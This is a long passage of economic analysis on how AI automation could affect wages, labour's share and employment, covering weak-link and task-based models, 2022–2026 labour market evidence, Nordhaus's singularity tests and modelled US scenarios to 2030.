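### Why the last task matters so much

The economic case for an avalanche rests on weak links, which are tasks that nobody can skip and that hold back total output however well the others are done. In a hypothetical economy, producing anything takes both paperwork and handiwork, which count equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output is then:

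output = 2 ÷ (1/paperwork + 1/handiwork)

Machines do all the paperwork and keep getting better at it, while people do all the handiwork and can never do more than one unit. In the last row of the table, machines learn to do handiwork too.

| Machine capacity | Output | Workers' total pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 75% |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.62 | 90% |
| 99 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
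| 99, for either task | 50 | 0.5 | 1% |

As long as only people can do handiwork, output can at most double, even with unlimited paperwork. Paperwork becomes so plentiful that an extra unit is worth almost nothing, and nearly all the income goes to the people doing handiwork, whose pay almost quadruples.

Once machines can do handiwork too, the economy divides its 100 units of capacity evenly between the two tasks. Output jumps to 50, but people supply only a hundredth of the capacity and receive a hundredth of the income. Their pay falls by three-quarters, back to where it started. With unlimited machines, their share of income would fall from 100 per cent to zero.

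The drop is this sudden only because the tasks are complements. If they were substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, labour's share would have fallen steadily while machines were still doing only paperwork, to 25 per cent at nine units of capacity and 9 per cent at 99.

Complements seem to be the more realistic case. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 per cent at the end of the 1990s to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power has exploded. This is what would happen if computers were doing the paperwork in the example. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, and give a formula for how much output grows if machines become infinitely good at some of them:

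output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is the tasks' share of costs and *σ* is the elasticity. If both are one half, output doubles, as in the example. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by only about 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5. Even infinite productivity in all cognitive work, taken to be a third of the economy, would raise output by 50 per cent at that elasticity and by less than 20 per cent at 0.3.

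Jones and Tonetti also simulated the long run under different assumptions about the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, labour's share of income eventually approaches 100 per cent. If machines end up doing everything, it falls to zero and growth explodes. In a simulation based on the history of American business since 1950, economic growth looks almost the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so economists could not tell from growth alone which outcome was coming. But if all machines improved as fast as those in the computer industry, full automation would make income infinite before 2060, which means the model would no longer be a usable guide.

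This work builds on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In that model, bottlenecks can hold back growth even when automation is widespread, but growth can explode if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the search for new ideas. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links.

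The weak-link argument supports part of Chace's claim, because pay could soar until late in the process and then drop. But the example assumes that anyone who loses a paperwork job can switch to handiwork, and it includes only two tasks, so it can't show how late the drop would come.

### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh's model has a range of tasks, so it can show when wages would fall. They break jobs into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing that a student looks confused. They rank these tasks by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. A new occupation only recombines tasks already on the list. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, involves describing what you want, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long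 before such systems existed.

Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. That level rises exponentially. Automation raises wages by increasing productivity, but it also lowers them by displacing workers. If the amount of machinery and equipment stays the same, wages first rise and then fall as automation spreads. Investment pushes wages back up, because people's remaining work is worth more when they have more machines to work with. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation.

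People lose the race once the fraction of tasks that machines can do is larger than:

capital ÷ (capital + labour)

In the formula, a unit of capital does the same amount of work as a unit of labour. Past this point, there aren't enough human-only tasks to employ everyone, so some people have to do tasks that machines can also do. Competition then lowers everyone's wage to what it costs to use a machine for the same work.

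Wages can collapse well before full automation. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2. Wages grow until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent by the time machines can do 91 per cent, even though only people can do the remaining 9 per cent. So human-only work does not protect pay until the very end, although Chace's argument might suggest that it does. Everybody in this model still has a job, because people accept whatever wage the market offers.

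Whether wages recover depends partly on whether there is a most complex task that people can do. Human brains have finite computing power, so Korinek and Suh think there may be. If so, machines eventually pass it, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. If human tasks have no such limit, the outcome depends on the speed of automation. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run, and their formulas give these results:

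| Remaining human-only tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | Wages collapse, then stagnate |

Faster automation helps workers at first because it puts plentiful capital to better use. Above 9 per cent a year, investment can't keep up with automation and wage growth slows. No economy has sustained growth close to 18 per cent, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

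Korinek and Suh then simulated four scenarios. Two use the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What happens to tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks a year | Rise indefinitely, while output grows by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do everything by year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
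| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do everything by year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but never all of them | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

Counting from the paper's publication in March 2024, full automation would arrive in 2044 in the slower AGI scenario and 2029 in the faster one, where wages would collapse in about 2027. In both scenarios, wages end up at just over a third of their starting level while output grows by 18 per cent a year. Wages collapse early because machines can already do 61 per cent of tasks at the start and make up 82 per cent of the combined capacity of machines and workers. Without new investment, wages would bottom out once machines could do 82 per cent of tasks.

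In the burst scenario, wages collapse even though there are still many tasks only humans can do, then recover once investment catches up. This differs from both the gradual and avalanche scenarios. The recovery might not make up for the savings and homes people lost while wages were low.

The path of wages also depends heavily on other assumptions. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even at the business-as-usual pace, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines do. But if AI also speeds up invention, wages can start growing again after a collapse.

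The drop would also look less sudden if workers were not interchangeable. In another version of the model, each person can do tasks only up to some level of complexity, and machines overtake people one after another. Each worker's pay then falls abruptly to the cost of using a machine, while a shrinking group at the top earns more and more. National statistics would show inequality growing for years, rather than the sudden drops that individual workers went through.

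### How pay can rise while labour's share falls

The average hourly wage is labour's share of income multiplied by output per hour of work, so it falls only if labour's share shrinks proportionally faster than output per hour grows. Between 1987 and 2019 the American labour share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent, which meant output per hour had to grow by 16 per cent to keep the average wage from falling. It grew by far more than that, so average pay rose.

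Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and argue that the falling labour share itself helped to raise wages. They show that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. If workers have plenty of machinery, shifting more of the work to it can raise output enough that wages rise even though labour's share falls. They estimate that the labour share is too high to maximise wages in all 12 rich countries they studied. For the United States, they find that a 1 per cent fall in the share raises average pay by about 2.4 per cent, and that the fall since 1954 accounts for 16 per cent of real wage growth up to 2019.

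These estimates are much less secure than the basic point because they depend on the unit used to measure capital. Autor and Kausik's equation compares the quantity of capital with the number of hours worked. The United States has well over $100 of capital for every hour of work, and a ratio above 1 makes a shift towards capital look very productive. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars puts the ratio below 1, and the estimated effect on wages changes sign.

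Autor and Kausik also make an exception for market power. If labour's share falls because dominant firms keep more of the money, output does not rise to compensate, and wages fall.

In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), better AI lowers wages only if it can replace labour very readily. Yango puts the threshold well above standard estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI. But a machine that can do everything a worker does would be close to a perfect substitute, so experience with earlier machines is a poor guide to its effects.

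### What would slow the change

Employers may take years to adopt machines that could already do the work. In *Transformative AI*, a speech at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) listed slow diffusion, implicit knowledge, trust in people and legal rules as temporary barriers, and separated them from more lasting reasons to employ people, such as religious belief. Temporary barriers give workers time to retrain, but they can also make the eventual change steeper. If machines became able to do another 5 per cent of jobs each year but firms held off for four years, a fifth of all jobs could be at risk when firms began to adopt them.

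A shortage of computing capacity would also slow automation, as in Restrepo's compute-binding transition. A shortage of money could slow it too. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* points out that workers' savings help pay for investment, so very fast automation could reduce its own funding by cutting wages. This limit disappears once machine owners' savings are enough to pay for further automation.

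Retirement allows an occupation to shrink without layoffs. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, an occupation that stops hiring loses a quarter of its workers in ten years. The hiring freeze hurts young people, who can't get in. A faster decline would require layoffs, unless many people left early or changed occupation by choice.

Everyone could also work less. The economist Alex Tabarrok, interviewed by Fortune (2026), compares 40 per cent unemployment to a three-day week, since both cut the amount of work by two-fifths. He says people spent about 30 per cent of their lives working in 1870 and spend about 10 per cent today, and that nobody would complain if AI brought this down to 5 per cent over the next 50 years. In Common Dreams' *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, the economist Dean Baker agrees that shorter hours are a familiar remedy for rising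 productivity.

Working hours have fallen a long way before, but slowly. The working week in American manufacturing fell from about 60 hours in 1900 to 45 in the mid-1920s and 40 in 1955, according to a congressional report from that year quoted in a Common Dreams article. That is a decline of about 0.7 per cent a year. At that rate, a five-day week would take about 70 years to shrink to the equivalent of three days.

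A three-day week would also be much better than 40 per cent unemployment only if hourly pay held up. To keep the same weekly pay, a worker would have to earn two-thirds more per hour. That is possible while people are the weak link, as in the handiwork example, but not if wages have collapsed. Employers would also have to agree to shorter hours. Fortune reports that even where AI has cut eight hours of work to as little as two, executives are not letting staff go home early. The Common Dreams article credits strong unions and the threat of mass strikes for the sharing of productivity gains after the Second World War.

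Laws reserving jobs for people could slow automation for as long as they lasted. But if such a law were repealed after 20 years, a whole profession could be replaced suddenly, because the machines might by then be far better and cheaper than when the law was passed.

### What would make it steeper

Competition pushes firms to automate quickly, as in Chace's story. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds that they may automate more than is good for them as a group, because a firm that replaces its staff keeps the whole saving but bears only a fraction of the resulting loss in consumer spending, while its rivals bear the rest. Falling wages slow this process by making people cheaper to employ, but they do not remove the incentive.

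Automation within a firm can also come in jumps. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which every task has to go well. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can concentrate on the others, which changes how much the firm would gain by automating those too. Firms may therefore automate several tasks at once even if AI improves smoothly. Until then, workers' income can rise because their remaining tasks become more valuable.

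*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also predicts jumps, but because consecutive steps done by AI need only one check. Suppose an insurance claim goes through five steps, each costing $10 when a person does it. AI can do a step for $1, but checking its work costs $10 each time a person takes over again. If AI can do only the second and fourth steps, automating either costs $11, so the firm leaves both to people. Once AI can also do the third step, it can do all three in a row for $13, including the check, which saves the firm $17. The firm then automates three steps at once, although AI has learned only one new step.

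Jobs could disappear unevenly even if AI improves steadily. Mertens and colleagues found that AI's success rate on text-based tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 per cent in mid-2024 to over 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. They call this broad, steady improvement a rising tide. But when AI improves at many kinds of work at once, people have fewer other jobs to move to, and many jobs could reach the point where machines are worth using within a few years of each other.

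A sudden collapse is more likely if the same general-purpose system can do many kinds of work. Engineers had to design the tractor and the telephone switch separately, but a company that buys an AI system for its accounts can try it on its contracts the next day. Software is also easy to copy. The blog Cold Takes expresses doubt that AI would push out low-skilled workers decades before high-skilled ones, because the tasks that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for machines.

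Some occupations would probably lose paid work before others, mainly because robots spread more slowly than software. Office workers could lose their jobs quickly while cleaners, builders and nurses kept theirs. The handiwork example suggests that physical work could then become very valuable, but millions of former office workers would compete to do it, and many would need training first.

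## What the economic data show so far

By late 2026, American statistics showed no sign of mass joblessness. The clearest change was among people in their early twenties, who were finding it harder to get hired in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to this.

The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it can fall because people stop looking. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that this happened in November. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, but the unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. The labour force had shrunk by a million over the year, which retirement and lower immigration might explain without AI. The share of adults with a job doesn't depend on how many people are looking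 for work, and it stood at 59.3 per cent, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

Rainey quotes an economist who called the November figures "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one. But hourly pay had risen by 3.0 per cent in a year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, and employers desperate for staff would normally raise pay faster than that. A single month is also weak evidence either way. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the previous two months.

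In October 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution looked for a broader shift. They expected large-scale automation by AI to reduce the number of people working in the occupations most at risk. Their account of the results, published by Brookings, showed that the mix of occupations was broadly stable 33 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed occupations had not risen either, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*. The study is good evidence against large job losses up to mid-2025, but it predates the much stronger AI agents of 2026, and its broad categories could hide a change in one age group.

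### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to look at age groups separately. It followed firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. It divided occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could potentially do or speed up. Software development and customer service are highly exposed.

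Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace (89 rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). The same calculation a year earlier gave 15 per cent. Older workers in exposed occupations did much better, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in those two groups grew by about 10 per cent.

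Firms mostly made this change by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Base pay changed little.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mainly had Claude do tasks for them, but did not fall similarly where people mainly used it for help. This is the best evidence in the study that AI is responsible, since higher interest rates would not obviously affect the first kind of occupation more.

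The 19 per cent shortfall has little effect on total employment in the sample. Exposed occupations employed about 57 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25, and that age group made up less than a tenth of the sample. Even if AI caused all of it, the shortfall would amount to at most about 1.2 per cent of the sample's jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent over the same period.

The main doubt is about education. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything else that made young graduates harder to place would look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and then adjusted for other differences between them. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth in the most exposed fifth lagged by this many percentage points:

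| Adjustment | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but adjusting for education cuts it by roughly half in one group of firms and by more than two-thirds in the other. None of the figures in the last two rows is statistically different from zero at the 5 per cent level. This might mean that AI is not the cause, or that the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree, which favours the second explanation.

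The exposed and unexposed occupations had also moved apart before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, but by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier position. The later decline was therefore not simply a return to normal. The pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

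### What happened in firms that adopted AI

If AI is causing the decline, firms that use it should be cutting back most. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tests this in Denmark by linking survey answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. The 2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. The study compares how pay and hours changed after chatbots arrived for people who used them and for similar people who didn't.

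Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no detectable effect on average pay or hours in Denmark by December 2024, and their estimates ruled out any effect larger than 2 per cent. The result held for daily users and in each of the 11 occupations studied. They also found that early-career employment was falling in Danish occupations exposed to AI, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use were not hiring fewer young people than other workplaces, so the firms adopting AI were not driving the decline.

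This seriously weakens the case that AI caused the American decline, but doesn't rule it out. Even at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used them on the job, which makes the comparison with workplaces that did promote them less informative. A firm might also stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI later, or because it has lost customers to a rival that already uses AI. The records end in 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own.

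A large effect so early would also have been surprising. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 19 per cent of workers reported saving over an hour a day. If each of them saved one hour of a 7.4-hour day, that would be about 2.6 per cent of total working time at those workplaces. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of these were new, such as checking what the AI had written, and about 17 per cent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on such tasks.

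Danish chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but too few switched to raise the average. People who switch occupations may be unusually ambitious, so AI may not have caused the difference.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in those that used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The estimated decline was 24.3 per cent for service workers, with no significant effect on top earners. It is hard to believe that chatbots slowed service workers' wage growth that much in about two years, so some other difference between the occupations seems a likelier cause. The payroll study, which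 used far more detailed data, found fewer jobs and steady pay instead.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would have predicted. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the gap arose because employers never hired the missing workers. This explanation and a drop in entry-level job adverts both fit the payroll evidence. Their share of postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in industries that use AI heavily, and almost unchanged in the economy as a whole.

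The report lists two other possible causes: companies may still be correcting for having hired far more people than usual during the pandemic, and higher interest rates have made expansion more expensive. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, which would have produced 33.4 million white-collar jobs instead of the actual 31.9 million. If annual growth after 2019 had been half a percentage point lower for some unrelated reason, the estimate of missing jobs would shrink by more than 1.1 million. The 700,000 fall is more reliable because it requires no assumption about the trend, though pandemic hiring could still explain much of it.

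Few American workers say they have lost a job because of AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 of them in the summer of 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6 per cent said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion. Three per cent of the American labour force would still be about five million people. But workers can easily be wrong about why they lost a job, and graduates who cannot find work usually do not know whether AI is the reason.

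Employers' reports also suggest a modest effect. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, cite surveys by two consulting firms. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026 only 14 per cent said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. PwC found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at least a few times a year, but only 32 per cent used it often. Because so many people still use AI rarely or never, the data so far mostly reflect the early stages of adoption.

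### Nordhaus's tests for a growth singularity

Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching growth singularity in the whole economy rather than in particular jobs. He began with consumer spending. If people spent a growing share of their money on the products whose prices were falling fastest, the most rapidly improving industries would come to dominate the economy and speed up growth. In American data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929, those products had instead lost share slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. Even if they had gained share, growth could not have become unlimited, because it would never have exceeded that of the fastest-improving industry.

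Production could do so. In Nordhaus's model, firms use labour and "information capital", meaning computers, software and the like, which keep getting more productive. Output then grows at this rate:

growth of output = *α* × (growth in capital's productivity + growth in the amount of capital) + (1 − *α*) × growth of labour

Here *α* is roughly capital's share of income. If firms can easily replace labour with information capital (an elasticity of substitution above 1), *α* rises towards 1 and labour stops holding back growth. Output can then be invested in more capital, which produces more output. Suppose *α* has reached 1, capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year, a fifth of output goes into new capital, and annual output starts at 30 per cent of the capital stock. If we ignore wear and tear, capital at first grows by 6 per cent a year and output by 16 per cent. About seven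 years later, capital is twice as productive, so it grows by 12 per cent a year and output by 22 per cent. After another seven years, output is growing by 34 per cent a year.

Nordhaus derived five tests from this model and added a sixth to check whether the official statistics were missing rapid progress. His 2017 revision gave these results, mostly from data ending between 2012 and 2015:

| Sign that a growth singularity is approaching | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
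|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had slowly fallen since 1960 | Negative |
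| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, though computer equipment's share had recently slipped | Positive |
| Industries that use computers show unexplained gains in productivity | No broad increase | Negative |

The sixth test works because, if computers were improving faster than the statistics recorded, the industries that used them would seem to become more productive for no visible reason.

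Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to estimate when the singularity would arrive. In his simulation, growth passed 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share of income passed 80 per cent. At the recent pace, the actual share would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate. He concluded that the singularity was not near. According to a summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the version he published in 2021 also tested whether capital was getting much cheaper and whether wage growth was accelerating, and neither test suggested a singularity.

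More recent data would not change Nordhaus's verdict much. The Productivity Institute puts growth in American output per hour at 2.0 per cent a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2025. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* puts it at 2.7 per cent a year since early 2023, well above the recent trend. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* gives 2.1 per cent for 2025 as a whole. Output per hour would take 26 years to double at 2.7 per cent a year, but less than four at Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent.

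Quarterly figures can give a misleading impression of a boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported annualised productivity growth of 4.9 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, but productivity was only 1.9 per cent higher than a year earlier. Annualised growth was 1.4 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

Capital's share has kept rising. In the last quarter of 2025, workers received 53.8 per cent of output in the nonfarm business sector, the lowest share on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), leaving 46.2 per cent for capital. At Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 points a year, capital would reach 80 per cent in the late 2090s, almost exactly when he expected. Labour's share began falling long before ChatGPT, so the decline is poor evidence of recent AI's effects. Autor and Kausik also argue that labour's share can fall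 while pay rises.

Wages also fail the 2021 test. After inflation, hourly compensation fell by 0.1 per cent over the year to mid-2026. This is evidence against a growth singularity in Nordhaus's model, where everybody has work and pay soars, but not against the economic singularity, which could push wages down to the cost of using a machine.

Extending a straight line is a crude way to predict something that is supposed to accelerate, and Nordhaus called such projections "primitive". One commenter on the forum summary objected that he used fairly little short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technology. His tests are better for detecting whether an acceleration has begun than for ruling one out later in the century.

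### What calm figures can show

Aggregate figures this steady are consistent with either a small effect of AI or the beginning of a large one. For example, AI could eliminate 0.2 per cent of jobs every year in one economy, while in another it eliminates 0.1 per cent in the first year and the rate doubles every year after that.

| Years since the start | Jobs lost at a steady pace | Jobs lost at a doubling pace |
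|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 25.5% |

No national statistic could reliably tell these economies apart after three years, but it would be fairly easy after five. The lack of a clear change in the data from 2022 to 2026 therefore rules out a large effect so far, but not a small one that keeps doubling.

The difference should appear sooner in data on smaller groups of workers, so the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure to AI. If the effect is growing, the gap between more and less exposed occupations should keep widening for people in their early twenties and then spread to older workers. There may be a hint of this spread among 26- to 30-year-olds. In the firms observed since 2021, their employment growth in the most exposed occupations lagged by 7.4 percentage points, but the lag was smaller and not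 statistically significant in the firms observed since 2018.

A rise in layoffs would be a stronger signal than weak hiring, because firms often stop recruiting for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, but they did not see this in their own data. How workers fare after a layoff also matters. If laid-off accountants soon found work at similar pay, the economy would be adapting as it has before. If they took longer to find work each year, or kept moving into worse-paid jobs, new work would not be replacing the old.

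Productivity data can help distinguish AI from the rival explanations. When a firm replaces junior staff with AI and produces as much as before, its output per hour rises, but a firm that stops hiring because interest rates are high has no such gain. If white-collar hiring kept falling while productivity in the same industries rose quickly, AI would be a much more convincing explanation. Repeating the Danish comparison with data from 2026 would also help, since many firms now use agents that can finish whole tasks.

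Some of AI's benefits will probably be slow to appear in the data. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* points out that standard statistics can miss jobs that new technologies create. Official figures could therefore show an old occupation shrinking well before they show a new one growing, which would make the early effects of AI look worse than they are.

If Chace is right that jobs would disappear in an avalanche, most of these indicators would give little warning, because unemployment would stay low until just before paid work ended. Tests of what AI and robots can do, and at what cost, would then be more useful evidence.

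So far the data don't match what Chace's view predicts for the years before the collapse. Chace expects people to change jobs more and more often, but in the payroll data both hiring and departures have slowed since 2022 for every age group. In the example of paperwork and handiwork, workers' pay and their share of income rose steeply before the crash, whereas in the United States labour's share is at a record low and pay has barely kept up with prices. Either the economy is not yet heading for a collapse, or machines are replacing people more gradually than Chace describes.

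## One modelled transition, the United States to 2030

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models what AI might do to the American economy by the start of 2030. The paper describes three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme, and gives no likelihoods for them.

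In Korinek's earlier model with Suh, everybody had a job at whatever wage the market offered. The new model adds unemployment, because people who lose one kind of job need time to find another. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in what people expect from the technology. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could bring growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, and growth in the extreme scenario is close to that, at about 15 per cent. But the paper gives all its equations and inputs, so anyone can check how the results follow from them.

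### What the model assumes

The model divides workers into two groups. The first works in cognitive occupations, meaning management, the professions, sales and office work, and makes up 62.4 per cent of Americans with jobs. The second includes builders, cooks, cleaners and drivers. In the model, AI affects only the first group.

This division is crude, since nurses and teachers count as cognitive workers even though AI can't bathe a patient. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can try their own assumptions, suggests that displaced programmers might become nurses, but in the model they would still be in the group that AI affects.

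The scenarios differ mainly in these assumptions about 2030:

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's paid work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption (how much of that work uses AI) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity with AI, compared with before | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.23 times |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
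| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of a job search outside one's own group | 17% | 8% | 4% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of people's work that involves AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 per cent. The 30 per cent in the extreme scenario is nearly half of all cognitive work.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. Judging by what people used Anthropic's Claude for, AI could affect 14 per cent of work, and people used AI for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 per cent of all work. In a Census Bureau survey from late 2025, 18 per cent of firms said they used AI, but Korinek and colleagues chose a lower adoption figure because those firms used it for only some of their work.

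The figures for 2030 are assumptions, though some are based on past data. The figure of 50 new tasks for every 100 automated comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for 1987–2017. In about half of conversations with Claude, and three-quarters of its use through other companies' software, people appear to hand over a task rather than get help with it. The extreme scenario assumes that this share rises to 90 per cent and that no new cognitive tasks appear for people.

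### The central calculation

The gain in the whole economy's productivity is roughly:

labour share × work AI can affect × adoption × gain per task

The gain per task is the natural logarithm of the productivity figure in the table, so a figure of 2.23 becomes 0.80. The model includes the labour share, set at 60 per cent of income, because AI's gains apply only to work that people were doing.

| Scenario | Calculation | Estimate | Model's exact result |
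|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Extreme | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 | 14.4% | 13.4% |

The estimate is slightly too high in the extreme scenario because tasks are complements (with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), so further gains in a task matter less as that task gets cheaper.

Halving any of the four numbers halves the estimate. If firms used AI for 30 per cent of the work it could affect instead of 60, the extreme scenario's gain would be about 7 per cent. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that the labour share fell to a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Starting from that figure would lower the estimate only from 14.4 to 12.7 per cent.

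GDP rises by much more than productivity because AI also makes it worthwhile to install more equipment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. The extra capital raises output by roughly 24 per cent, while higher unemployment lowers it by roughly 5 per cent. Combined with the 13 per cent productivity gain, this makes output about 1.33 times what it would have been without AI (1.13 × 1.24 × 0.95).

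In the model, faster scientific research adds very little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would have been, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take years to add up. But the model does not include AI research speeding up AI, except through the gains assumed from the start. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. It also says that more than one economist who reviewed the model thought it might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technology.

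### The results for 2030

Without AI, the model's economy would grow by 2 per cent a year. The table compares GDP and wages with their levels in that case.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
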